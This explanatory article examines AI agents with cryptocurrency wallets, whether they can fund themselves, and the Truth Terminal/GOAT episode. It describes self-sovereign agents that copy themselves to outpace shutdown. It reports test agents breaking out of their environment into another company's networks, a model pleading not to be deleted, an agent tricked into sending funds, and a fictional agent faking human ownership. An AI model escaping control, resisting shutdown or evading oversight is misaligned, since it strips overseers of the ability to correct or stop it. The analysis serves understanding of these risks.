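# AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets and the prospect of self-funding AI

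## What AI agents, wallets and tokens are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions, such as posting on social media, running code or sending payments. Since 2024, some people and companies have given agents access to cryptocurrency wallets. Some of these agents promoted tokens or launched their own, and traders pushed the paper value of a few of those tokens into the millions of dollars. These cases raise the questions of whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing, and what would happen if one did so while no person owned it or was responsible for it.

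### From language model to agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text and cannot open a web page or move money. An agent combines the model with an ordinary program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model a prompt containing the task, some background and a list of tools, each with a short description. The model replies in an agreed format, naming a tool and giving the details it needs, such as a phrase to search for, a post to publish, or an amount of money and the address to send it to. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) similarly describes a model that interprets instructions in everyday language, plans, and uses tools to reach outside resources.

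The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The program creates the appearance of memory by saving text in a file or database and pasting it back into later prompts. An agent can show a stable personality and recall last week's conversations because the program gives the model the same character description and a selection of old notes at every turn.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that runs on a language model, holds funds over time, and plans and executes transactions without needing human approval for each one. The definition excludes assistants that wait for a person to confirm, trading bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice.

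The loop normally has an operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The operator writes the character description, chooses the tools, and can require approval before any payment, change the agent or switch it off. An outsider who sees a post or a payment from an agent's account usually cannot tell whether the model produced it unprompted, the operator steered the model, or the operator did it by hand. Setting up such an agent now takes little skill. Marino and Juels list several free kits, among them AgentKit from the exchange company Coinbase and ElizaOS, a framework whose ready-made agents include one that launches memecoins and promotes them.

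### Keys, signatures and ownership

A blockchain is a ledger of balances and payments, and many separately run computers each keep a copy of it. Software can create a blockchain account for free, without giving a name. A bank asks a customer for a name and documents, and can afterwards monitor, delay or refuse payments. *Ethereum accounts*, a documentation page for one of the largest blockchain networks, describes how an account is created. Software picks a random private key of 64 hexadecimal characters, one of roughly 10^77 possibilities. It computes a public key from the private key, and then computes an address, which works like an account number, from the public key. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to get the private key from the address.

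To make a payment, the software writes a short message, such as "send 5 ether from this address to that one", uses the private key to compute a signature for it, and broadcasts both. The computers on the network check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, then record the payment. They cannot check whether a person, a company's server or a language model's tool call initiated it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to open accounts and transfer funds "without registration or identification" among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI.

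A wallet is a blockchain address together with the private key that controls it. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the tool that manages the key. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys and signs transactions. Because a key is only information, anyone who has a copy can spend the money, and nobody can prove from the ledger that a second copy does not exist. An operator who creates a wallet for an agent may well keep the key, and so may a company that provides the wallet service. Users do not always know who holds the key. CryptoPotato's *Pump.fun Wants to Make Token Launches Fairer* mentions a dispute about this at the token site Pump.fun. Mark Karpelès, a former head of the exchange Mt. Gox, analysed the code and concluded that when users migrated their keys to a new system, the keys went to an outside custodian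 that decrypted and stored them.

A program that can access a private key can hold and spend money in practice, but the law does not regard it as the owner. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, that traces many of the legal problems around AI partly to AI's lack of legal personality, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Legal personality lets a company, for instance, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Commission raised granting AI some form of it as a radical option but did not propose doing so. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, by contrast, enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI systems personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) summarises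 an Ohio bill that would expressly forbid an AI system to own property.

An agent can also pay without cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels point to products from card networks and payment companies that let an agent spend from a consumer's account. Every such purchase is linked to a customer whom the bank has identified. Cryptocurrency matters most when there is no such customer.

### Smart contracts, stablecoins and memecoins

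Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which can hold their own balances and pay them out according to their code. After a contract is deployed, usually nobody can alter it, including its author. On Ethereum, a contract has no private key and acts only when a transaction reaches it, so unlike an agent, it cannot start anything itself. An agent with a wallet can call smart contracts and deploy new ones.

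A token is a unit that such a program tracks in what is in effect a table of addresses and balances. A stablecoin, such as the widely used USDC, is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins suit an agent that has bills in dollars, but the issuer can block an address and freeze the tokens in it, much as a bank can freeze an account. A memecoin is a token that carries no claim on earnings or assets, and its price depends on attention. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, compare trading in tokens without verifiable fundamentals to Keynes's beauty contest, in which each judge tries to guess whom the other judges will pick.

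Blockworks' *Pump Token Transparency Filing* explains that memecoin creators used to have to deploy a contract and put up money for buyers and sellers to trade against, and buyers had to trust the creator not to withdraw that money. Pump.fun, which a company registered in England has run on the Solana blockchain since January 2024, replaced all this with a form in a web browser. The Block's *Pump.fun shifts token deployment fees to first buyers* (2024) reports that the site moved its creation fee from the creator to the first buyer in August 2024. From then on, a person could create a coin without buying any of it. The site's help page, *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun* by Fire Doji, still lists creation without a purchase as free. The procedure doesn't require consent from the person or thing a coin is named after, so a stranger can launch a token about somebody else's agent.

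Marino, Naviglio and colleagues give the following figures for the first sale as of September 2025. The site's program creates one billion tokens, offers 793.1 million for sale and sets the rest aside. Buyers trade with the program itself, which sets the price by formula. The program starts as if it held 30 SOL (Solana's currency) and 1,073 million tokens, although the 30 SOL are fictitious. At every trade, it keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Each purchase adds SOL and removes tokens, which raises the price.

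Suppose the first buyer pays 1 SOL. The site deducts a fee of 1.25%, of which 0.3 percentage points go to the coin's creator, and the buyer receives about 34 million tokens. A second buyer pays 10 SOL, receives about 251 million tokens and pushes the price to nearly 1.9 times its starting level. If the first buyer now sells everything, the program pays out about 1.68 SOL. If the second buyer then does the same, they get back about 9.05 of their 10 SOL. Fees on the four trades total 0.27 SOL, and the rest of the second buyer's loss is the first buyer's profit. Just before the sales began, the coin's market capitalisation (last price times number of tokens) was about 52 SOL, but the program held less than 11 SOL to pay sellers.

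Gafarov (2026) states in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* that sellers can never take out more SOL than buyers have put in, and that early profit is a transfer from later buyers. The creator's share of the fee also comes from buyers' money, but the creator earns it on every trade, whether the price rises or falls and whether or not they hold any of the coin. Creators sometimes buy through additional wallets at launch, which makes their own purchases look like outside demand. CryptoPotato reports that Pump.fun plans a special fee on such trades from 4 December 2026.

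Once buyers have put in about 85 SOL, the coin "graduates", meaning the program moves that money and the reserved tokens to an ordinary exchange pool, where trading continues. Few coins get this far. In the last quarter of 2024, when tokens linked to AI agents first drew wide attention, the daily share of coins that graduated stayed below 2%, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). In September 2025 creators launched 655,770 coins, and 4,338 graduated, or about 0.66%. Gafarov counted 200,443 launches in 88 hours at the end of September 2026, more than 2,000 an hour, and among those with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL. A coin linked to an agent that reached even a modest price was therefore a rare exception, and its success is weak evidence of what the next agent's coin would bring in.

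### Why running costs matter

An agent costs money for as long as it runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that might sustain themselves, adds up five costs: calls to the model, outside tools and services, the rented server and its storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts and retries. Calls to the model are often the largest cost for a busy agent. Providers commonly charge by the amount of text sent and received, and each call resends the accumulated history, so long tasks grow more expensive as they proceed. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model avoids the charge per call but has to rent or buy the hardware.

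The cost of running an agent varies widely. Qu and colleagues cite about one dollar an hour as a very low figure, reported for one system (MiniMax M2.5) under certain configurations, and add that some popular agent frameworks consume far more. One dollar an hour is $24 a day, or roughly $8,800 a year. To cover that from the creator's 0.3% on Pump.fun alone, a coin would need $8,000 of trading every day. A popular coin easily reaches that volume, but the typical coin hardly trades at all.

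Most abandoned software stops running because its bills go unpaid. A card expires, the hosting company sends reminders, and the company eventually deletes the server. This happens even if nobody decides that the program is dangerous or remembers that it exists. Qu and colleagues are concerned that an agent that could pay its own bills might keep running after its operator had lost interest or disappeared.

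Money removes only this limit. The same paper notes that an agent with a full wallet still depends on a particular host or account, and that shutting down the machine disables the agent regardless of its balance. The agent also needs a provider willing to sell it computing power without asking who the customer is. A large holding of memecoins may not help much if selling them collapses the price.

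### The main episodes by date

- 2024: Truth Terminal, an agent with a wallet that held the memecoin GOAT, promotes the coin, and its value soars.
- 2024: Spore.fun begins an experiment with agents that run inside secure hardware and launch their own tokens.
- 2025: An attacker gets the agent aixbt to send away ether worth about $100,000, in Marino and Juels' account.
- 2025: Developers publish x402, a standard through which websites can charge agents in stablecoins.
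- 2025: An agent publishes more than 2,000 blog posts and earns about $200 in a week, according to a report that Qu and colleagues cite.
- 2026: The agent Lobstar Wilde, meaning to give a stranger a small tip, sends tokens with a quoted value in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

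## What self-funding, autonomous and ownerless mean

Allen and colleagues list, among misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency, the claim that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own and is therefore autonomous. This claim conflates at least six conditions. An agent may have a wallet address, control the private key, decide how to spend the money, earn money, cover its own costs, or be impossible for its operator to stop. Any of these can be true while the next is false.

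### Six separate facts about an agent and its money

Suppose Mara runs an agent that writes a newsletter about shipping. She creates a wallet on her phone and puts its address in the agent's online profile, and readers send $300 to it. Anyone can look up "the agent's wallet" and see the balance, but the key is on Mara's phone, so the agent can't spend any of the money.

Mara then copies the key to the agent's server so that the agent's software can sign payments, and sets it to sign only after she confirms each one. The agent now has the key, but Mara still makes the decisions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) separates these two functions within wallet software: one part stores the key and signs, and another enforces rules and obtains the user's consent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends limits like Mara's, including spending caps, approved recipients, emergency revocation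 and human approval for payments above a set amount. An agent can also make the decisions without holding the key, if a wallet company keeps the key and signs whatever the agent requests.

Next, Mara stops requiring confirmations and gives the agent $500 to buy shipping data. The agent compares suppliers, picks one and pays. It has decided how to spend the money but has earned none of it.

The newsletter later attracts 40 subscribers at $5 a month. The agent earns $200 but costs $350 to run, and Mara pays the difference. Reports of real agents often give only the revenue. For example, Qu and colleagues cite a builder's LinkedIn post for the revenue of the agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, but they give no costs. At one dollar an hour, the very low figure they mention for another system, running the agent for a week would cost $168 and leave $32, while at two dollars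 an hour it would lose $136.

Suppose subscriptions reach $600 a month and the agent pays every bill itself. The server account is still in Mara's name, so she can delete the server. The money would stay at the address, but the agent would no longer be running to spend it. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, describe this as the usual position: owners can end an agent's activity at any moment, and the company that provides the model can do the same by banning the account.

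An agent can also end up outside its operator's control without earning anything. Suppose Mara paid for five years of hosting in advance and her agent never had a customer. If she then lost her login details, she might have no practical way to stop it, although the hosting company could.

Disobedience is a separate matter. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and entered the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's approval. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about the incident, classes those agents as rogue but not sovereign. They ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computing power, and someone could ultimately have shut them down.

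### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues have the most detailed definition of an agent that would combine all of these capacities. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
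- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

They arrange the path towards such an agent in four levels.

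| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out tasks of many steps with software tools | A human sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control funds, buy services and at least break even | The agent, from its income | Whoever controls its host or account |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue through copies when one copy stops | The agent, from its income | Shutdowns that outpace new copies |
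| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | The agent, from its income | Several parties acting together |

Even at the fourth level, an agent need not choose its own purpose. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue goals set by a developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and adapt only how they pursue them. An agent also need not keep what it earns. They describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy has an independent wallet, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet also gives the developer a means of control, because withdrawing the money hinders every copy at once.

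The third level requires new working copies to appear faster than other parties remove old ones, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. This condition concerns averages, so a small group can still die out by bad luck. In the simplest mathematical model, every copy has the same independent chance of multiplying or disappearing. If each copy produces new ones at a rate of four a month and is removed at a rate of three, a line that starts from a single copy has a three in four chance of dying out. Real shutdowns are unlikely to be independent, since one hosting company might remove every copy on its machines on the same day.

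Qu and colleagues argue that agents of this kind are a near-term possibility, but they acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists.

### Breaking even, and the difference a gift makes

The test for the second level is an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over a chosen period, and E[R] is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The right-hand side adds the running costs over the same period, in order: the model, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and retries.

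In an invented example, an agent sells short market summaries at $2 each, with forecast sales of 90 a week, or $180. It spends $95 on the model, $20 on data, $15 on its server, $5 on transaction fees and $30 on failed attempts. These costs total $165, leaving $15. A 16% rise in the price of model calls would put it at a loss.

Now suppose that sales fall to 60 summaries a week while costs stay the same. The agent takes in $120 and loses $45 a week. A stranger who finds it amusing sends it $5,000. That week, the agent receives 31 times its costs, and a journalist could fairly report that it has "made" more than $5,000. The following week it loses $45 again. The gift covers these losses for 111 weeks, so the agent could pay its bills for just over two years without its business ever breaking even.

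If the gift counts as revenue, the result depends on the period chosen. The agent passes over one year, when it receives $11,240 and spends $8,580, but fails over three years, when it receives $23,720 and spends $25,740. Qu and colleagues describe revenue as coming from activities with measurable market value, such as paid digital work or trading, which would exclude a gift. Excluding it seems better, because a donor who keeps an agent running is a sponsor, even if the donor is anonymous and never asks for anything.

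The inequality also has no term for human labour. If this agent's operator spends three hours a week repairing it, and hiring someone else to do so would cost $20 an hour, the agent receives a hidden subsidy of $60 a week, four times its surplus in the good weeks. An operator who pays for the model through a personal account provides a larger hidden subsidy. An agent is therefore self-funding only if its own income covers its running costs over a stated period, without subsidy.

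An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money after several bad weeks, which is why Qu and colleagues mention reserves. They also argue that profits from a narrow speciality or occasional good periods could be enough to sustain an agent.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain as something that can go bankrupt but can't die. In this account, the agent freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later. The paper is a work of speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035. Its description fits a smart contract, whose code stays on the ledger, better than an agent that runs on a language model, which also needs a computer, its saved files and a program to start it again. If a hosting company has already deleted the server, adding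 money to the wallet doesn't restart the agent.

### Two meanings of autonomy

In their survey, Allen and colleagues trace much of the confusion about wallets to two research fields that use "autonomous" differently. AI researchers apply the word to a system that acts on what it perceives and learns rather than strictly following rules written in advance. Blockchain developers apply it to smart contracts because outsiders can't easily tamper with them, censor them or shut them down. Allen and colleagues call the first sense intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy.

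A program's ability to act without help is separate from how hard it is to stop. A smart contract that pays out by a fixed formula understands nothing, yet it can be very hard to stop. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Stopping it in 2016 required a disputed change to the rules of the whole network. A capable research agent on a company's server may plan for hours without help, but an administrator can end it with one command.

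Allen and colleagues think a wallet adds neither kind of autonomy, since it doesn't make an agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. The agent gains automation, meaning its software can trade and pay without a person approving every step, but ordinary financial companies can offer that too. The survey does accept the narrower claim that blockchains can process an agent's payments like anyone else's and that they make it harder for a third party to block those payments.

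Some writers measure an agent's autonomy by how much a person takes part in its work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) states that autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, regardless of its tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. On this measure, Mara made her agent more autonomous when she dropped the confirmations, though its model, tools and wallet stayed the same, and she could reverse the change in a minute.

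Qu and colleagues are much more confident than Allen and colleagues that such agents can arise soon, but they agree that an agent can fund itself and still be easy to stop, which is the point that matters most for judging actual cases. At Qu and colleagues' second level, the agent has money and covers its costs, but whoever controls its host can switch it off. In the survey's terms, it has automation and perhaps considerable intelligence autonomy, but little execution autonomy. It would first become hard to stop at the third level, where it persists through copies.

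Researchers differ over how much the wallet matters. Qu and colleagues call cryptographic wallets a necessary building block, because control depends on a key rather than on an account belonging to an identified person. Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as agents that nobody can shut down, and say only that such an agent may also have a wallet. Each position is reasonable for a different stage of an agent's operation. While an operator is present, a company card can serve the same purpose as a wallet. The wallet matters more after the operator has gone, because a bank will normally restrict an account when it learns that the customer has died, whereas a blockchain does not tie a wallet to an identified person.

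Hu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call "sovereignty". An autonomous agent acts without continuous oversight, though a higher power may still take control of it, while a sovereign agent operates where no higher power can override its decisions. Qu and colleagues require only that their agent make shutdown by a single party difficult in practice.

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had worked with "decentralized" agents and found no shared understanding of the term. A manager at a blockchain-based financial services company pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on a blockchain, and that the agents interact on centralised platforms. A developer at a decentralised cloud company said he had built an agent whose email and Twitter accounts even he couldn't access. He also described a system in which a single key, a group of keyholders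 or a vote controls updates to the agent. Whoever can update an agent can change what it does, so people can still control an agent whose developer is locked out of its day-to-day operation.

### What it takes to be ownerless

"Ownerless" can mean that the law recognises no owner, that nobody can find the owner, or that the owner has stopped acting. These situations look alike from outside. In the law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its suppliers. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps running, and the only change is that nobody knows who the owner is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses deliberate concealment, in which someone controls an agent through anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

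People could have reasons to appear not to own an agent. Fagan discusses a worry of the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes when they could program it to do their bidding, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. Such an agent would have no owner on paper, but a person would still control it. In Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent instead pretends to have an owner. Their imagined standard requires every agent to have a human owner, and the agent gets round it by paying people to pass identity checks, so the register shows a verified owner whom nobody ever meets.

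Fagan argues that property law could give most such agents an owner. If the software sits on a server that only one person or company uses, that person or company would own it. If it runs in a large shared cloud, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it would own it. The second rule works only if somebody can get that access, so it would be least useful against the agents that cause the most concern, those that nobody can get into.

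For these reasons, the absence of a name on a register is poor evidence of whether an agent has an owner. A practical definition is based on what people do and can do. An agent is ownerless if it keeps running although no person controls it, pays for it or is accountable for it.

### Questions to ask about each case

The distinctions so far lead to six questions, some of which are much easier to answer from public records than others.

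1. Who holds the private key? The ledger can't settle this, so the answer has to come from the operator, the wallet provider, the code or the hardware.
2. Who approves the agent's actions? This covers posts as well as payments, since a post that promotes a token can move far more money than a transfer.
3. Where does the money come from? Customers, other traders, donors and the operator can all send money to the same address. The ledger gives the sending address but not the reason.
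4. Who pays the bills? Charges for models and servers often go to a card or company account that no outsider sees, so a full wallet doesn't show that the agent pays for itself.
5. Who can stop it? The candidates include the operator, the hosting company, the model provider and, where the agent relies on stablecoins, the issuer.
6. What happens if the operator vanishes tomorrow? Somewhere there is a first bill, expired password or fault that needs the operator's attention, and the agent lasts until then.

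#### A trading bot whose owner has died

Suppose a man dies after installing a trading bot on a rented server. The bot buys one token whenever its price falls by 5% and sells it after the price rises by 5%. Because the bot follows fixed rules, it doesn't meet *SoK*'s definition of a financial agent, but the six questions still apply to it.

The key is on the server and perhaps also on a laptop in the man's flat. Nobody approves the trades. The starting money was his, and any gains come from other traders. His bank card pays for the server. The hosting company can stop the bot, and so can his heirs if they find the password or persuade the company to act.

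The answer to the sixth question is that the bot, whose operator has already vanished, trades until the bank cancels the card and the hosting company deletes the server. It could have $50,000 in its wallet and still stop over an unpaid $20 bill, because it has no instructions for paying bills. An agent can therefore earn more than it costs to run and still be unable to pay those costs.

If the hosting company instead accepted stablecoins and the bot renewed its own rental, the bot could run for as long as its trades stayed profitable and nothing broke. No living person would direct it or pay for it, so it would be close to ownerless despite having no intelligence. Legally, it would presumably still belong to the man's estate, and the hosting company could still delete it.

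Hu and Fangting point out that a program that loses its owner also loses the person who monitors and corrects it. They expect an agent's behaviour to drift as its memory grows and as newer models replace old ones. The simple bot's rules won't drift, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that the world can change around a system that stays the same. A rule that made money in one market may lose it in another. An agent built on a rented language model may also stop at once if the provider withdraws the model, even if the provider didn't mean to stop the agent, while the simple bot would carry on trading.

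#### An operator who promises never to intervene

Suppose instead that an operator launches an agent, gives it a wallet and announces that she will never interfere. For a year she keeps her promise and the agent approves all its own actions, so people who follow it have some reason to treat its posts and payments as the model's work.

She still has the server login, the account with the model provider and a copy of the key. She could stop the agent or empty its wallet at any time, so her promise has given it no execution autonomy. The promise also doesn't pay the agent's bills. If she vanishes, the agent stops when her accounts lapse, as it would have without the announcement.

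Outsiders also can't check whether the operator has kept her word. One developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that people trust such agents because the agents hold the keys, so no human can suddenly sell everything. That reasoning fails if a human also has a copy of them. The operator could destroy her copy, but she would have difficulty proving it. Secure enclaves exist partly to replace a promise about keys with technical evidence.

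If she gave up the key, she would still control the server. If she gave up the server login as well, the hosting company and the model provider could still stop the agent. Each step removes only one party's control over one thing, so finding out whether anybody can still stop the agent means checking everyone who controls something it needs.

Her promise may not free her from responsibility either. Allen and colleagues discuss the US prosecution of Roman Storm over Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. As they describe it, the legal argument concerned maintaining the service more than writing the code. They ask who counts as the operator when an agent deploys and runs services itself, but they don't answer the question. If courts applied similar reasoning to agents, a person who paid for the server every month could legally be operating the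 agent, even if she had never told it what to do.

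## Truth Terminal and who controlled its money

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, built it in 2024 and still runs it. It became known as "the first AI millionaire" after strangers sent memecoins to a wallet in its name and traders pushed up their price. The model wrote the posts that attracted the money, but Ayrey chose which ones went out, and he and other people decided what happened to the wallet.

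### Two chatbots and a mock religion

In early 2024, Ayrey spent his evenings talking to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model about subjects such as consciousness. To get his evenings back, he set two copies of the model to talk to each other automatically, an arrangement Blake Dodge describes in *Slop World*, a profile of Ayrey in the newsletter Pirate Wires. Ayrey's instructions steered one copy towards self-awareness and consciousness. The other copy received a prompt, then popular among hobbyists, that took it out of its usual role as a helpful assistant by having it simulate a computer. Ayrey put the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

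The site collected about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey said about a third drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two models made up a religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet, and wrote scripture for it. Ayrey thought the joke was likely to spread and wrote a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se)*, according to the *Truth Terminal* page on Solana Compass, a directory of projects connected with the Solana blockchain.

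Ayrey then tried to make a model that talked like him, so that it could take his side of an endless conversation with Claude. He took a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on logs of his own chats. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, he told Zarinah Agnew that the extra training data came to about 500 megabytes. By his account, a coding mistake filled the data with exchanges in which Claude refused his requests, often for crude jokes. The finished model produced obscene jokes, sermons about goatse and pleas not to be deleted.

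Those pleas later attracted a lot of attention, but they are weak evidence that the model wanted anything, because Ayrey had trained it to imitate a man who spent months discussing consciousness with chatbots and coaxing them to break their rules. Ayrey himself told Agnew that such models "put on really good simulations of people", and warned against believing that they have a soul.

Ayrey gave the model an account on X, probably in June 2024. Dodge dates this to July, but the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme records Ayrey replying to the account on 17 June. Ayrey revealed himself as its creator only in mid-July, so for its first month there was no public statement of who ran the account.

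### The Andreessen grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was among the account's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 he publicly discussed money with it. The account posted requests for a new processor, further tuning, "financial security" and, according to Solana Compass, a stipend for Ayrey. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that it also proposed a token that only people who had engaged enough with the account could buy. Andreessen offered an unconditional one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin, which the account accepted in a post.

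MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a Spanish-language article from June 2026, reports that when Andreessen asked for a bitcoin address, the model made one up. Nobody had a private key to that address, so the model could not have received the grant there. The article adds that any money sent to it would have vanished forever. That may overstate the danger, because bitcoin addresses contain check characters and wallet software rejects most invented ones. Ayrey created a real wallet and posted its address instead.

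MDZ published this account two years after the event, so it deserves less weight than a record from the time, but it does fit the earlier reports. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* mentions that Conor Grogan, of the exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet, and that the bot's creator confirmed the money had arrived. If a person generated the wallet, a person had its private key from the first day.

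According to MDZ, the first $1,000 of the grant went to Ayrey for connecting the model to an image generator. Ayrey also controlled the wallet, so only his own judgement limited the price, although the payment looks like a purchase by the model and the idea may well have come from text the model generated.

### A stranger launches GOAT

Over the following months, the account posted about a "new species of goatse" and vowed to continue until "Goatseus Maximus" existed. On 10 October 2024, an anonymous user replied to one of its posts with a link to a new Solana token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports only that "somebody" launched it on Pump.fun. The account endorsed the coin. Some users had been posting at the bot for months to get its attention, in case an official token ever rewarded them. The Defiant reports that this activity had been dwindling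 until GOAT appeared.

GOAT's market capitalisation reached $150 million in less than four days and passed $300 million within a week. At the coin's highest recorded price, $1.3669, its one billion tokens had a quoted value of nearly $1.37 billion. The price then fell for most of the next two years. The market capitalisation was $130.6 million in a 2025 copy of The Block's *Goatseus Maximus Price*, and $101.74 million on 1 August 2025 according to *Goatseus Maximus Price Today*, from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. By 25 June 2026 it had fallen to $12.33 million, according to Edgeman's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week* (2026). It had recovered slightly by 22 August 2026, when MEXC's *Goatseus Maximus Price Analysis* listed the token at $0.0152, 98.9% below its peak, for a total of about $15 million.

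A rumour soon spread that the bot had launched the coin. Ayrey corrected it on 13 October 2024. According to Coinlive, he wrote that the bot had promoted GOAT but was not directly responsible for launching it, and that Truth Terminal was a study of how memes spread, not a crypto project. Andreessen denied owning the coin or having any connection to it.

The rumour that an AI had launched the coin persisted despite the correction. The Daily Dot quoted a viral post in which the account AISafetyMemes claimed that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 "to help it escape into the wild" and that it had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Sixteen days after Ayrey's post, blocmates' *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (2024) presented an interview with Ayrey himself as an account of how AI launched a meme coin. Some research papers have repeated the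 mistake.

Mistakenly crediting the model with launching GOAT changes what the case is evidence of, even though launching a coin on Pump.fun only involves filling in a form. If the model had launched the coin, it would have proposed a token to an investor in July and carried out the plan in October, which would look like an AI pursuing money over several months. But somebody else launched it, and it wasn't the kind of token the bot's posts had proposed, since anyone could buy GOAT whether or not they had engaged with the account.

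Other people owned nearly all of the GOAT supply, though the viral version also treats the coin's value as the bot's wealth. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by Arkham, a company that traces blockchain addresses, counted 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet on 15 October, or 0.19% of the supply.

### How Ayrey chose the posts

Early reports differ on how independently the account posted. Arkham describes an agent that tweets autonomously, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the endorsement of GOAT an "apparently independent choice". Blockworks says in its later timeline that Ayrey approved the posts and that calling GOAT an "AI agent memecoin" is therefore only half true.

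Ayrey's own statements support the later version. He told Agnew that he selects "branches", which are alternative continuations that the model generates from the same starting text. He picks out the interesting parts and has the model continue from there, working towards something novel. He added that the bot did not yet fit clearly into discussions of agents. In the Pirate Wires profile, he refers to "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". His account is more credible than the impressions of people who saw only the finished posts, because he knows how the system works and had little reason to play down the independence that made it famous.

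In an ordinary agent, a program carries out whatever action the model names, but here Ayrey chose which of the model's outputs to act on. This gave him considerable influence even if he never wrote a word himself. Suppose that one in twenty of the model's continuations endorses a certain coin. A single continuation will probably contain no endorsement, but someone who reads ten has a 40% chance of finding at least one to publish. The model would have written every word of the post, but the decision to endorse would be largely the reader's. Judging whose endorsement it was would therefore depend heavily on how many continuations Ayrey usually read and what the rejected ones contained.

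Ayrey was not strict about what he approved, however. Dodge reports that the account once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Strangers could evidently steer the model, and Ayrey let at least some of the results through. He eventually built a filter to reduce the number of crypto messages reaching the model.

The model also had less control over its money than over its posts. Dodge writes that in later conversations on a private forum, it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoins. No coins moved, because the model could not sign payments. If it had been able to, a single offer could have emptied the wallet.

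### What was in the wallet

The Solana wallet became publicly known in October 2024, after a user on X prompted the bot to create one and the account replied with an address. Arkham says the bot created the wallet but relied on human intermediaries to do so. The post itself shows only that someone gave the model an address to post, or posted it by hand.

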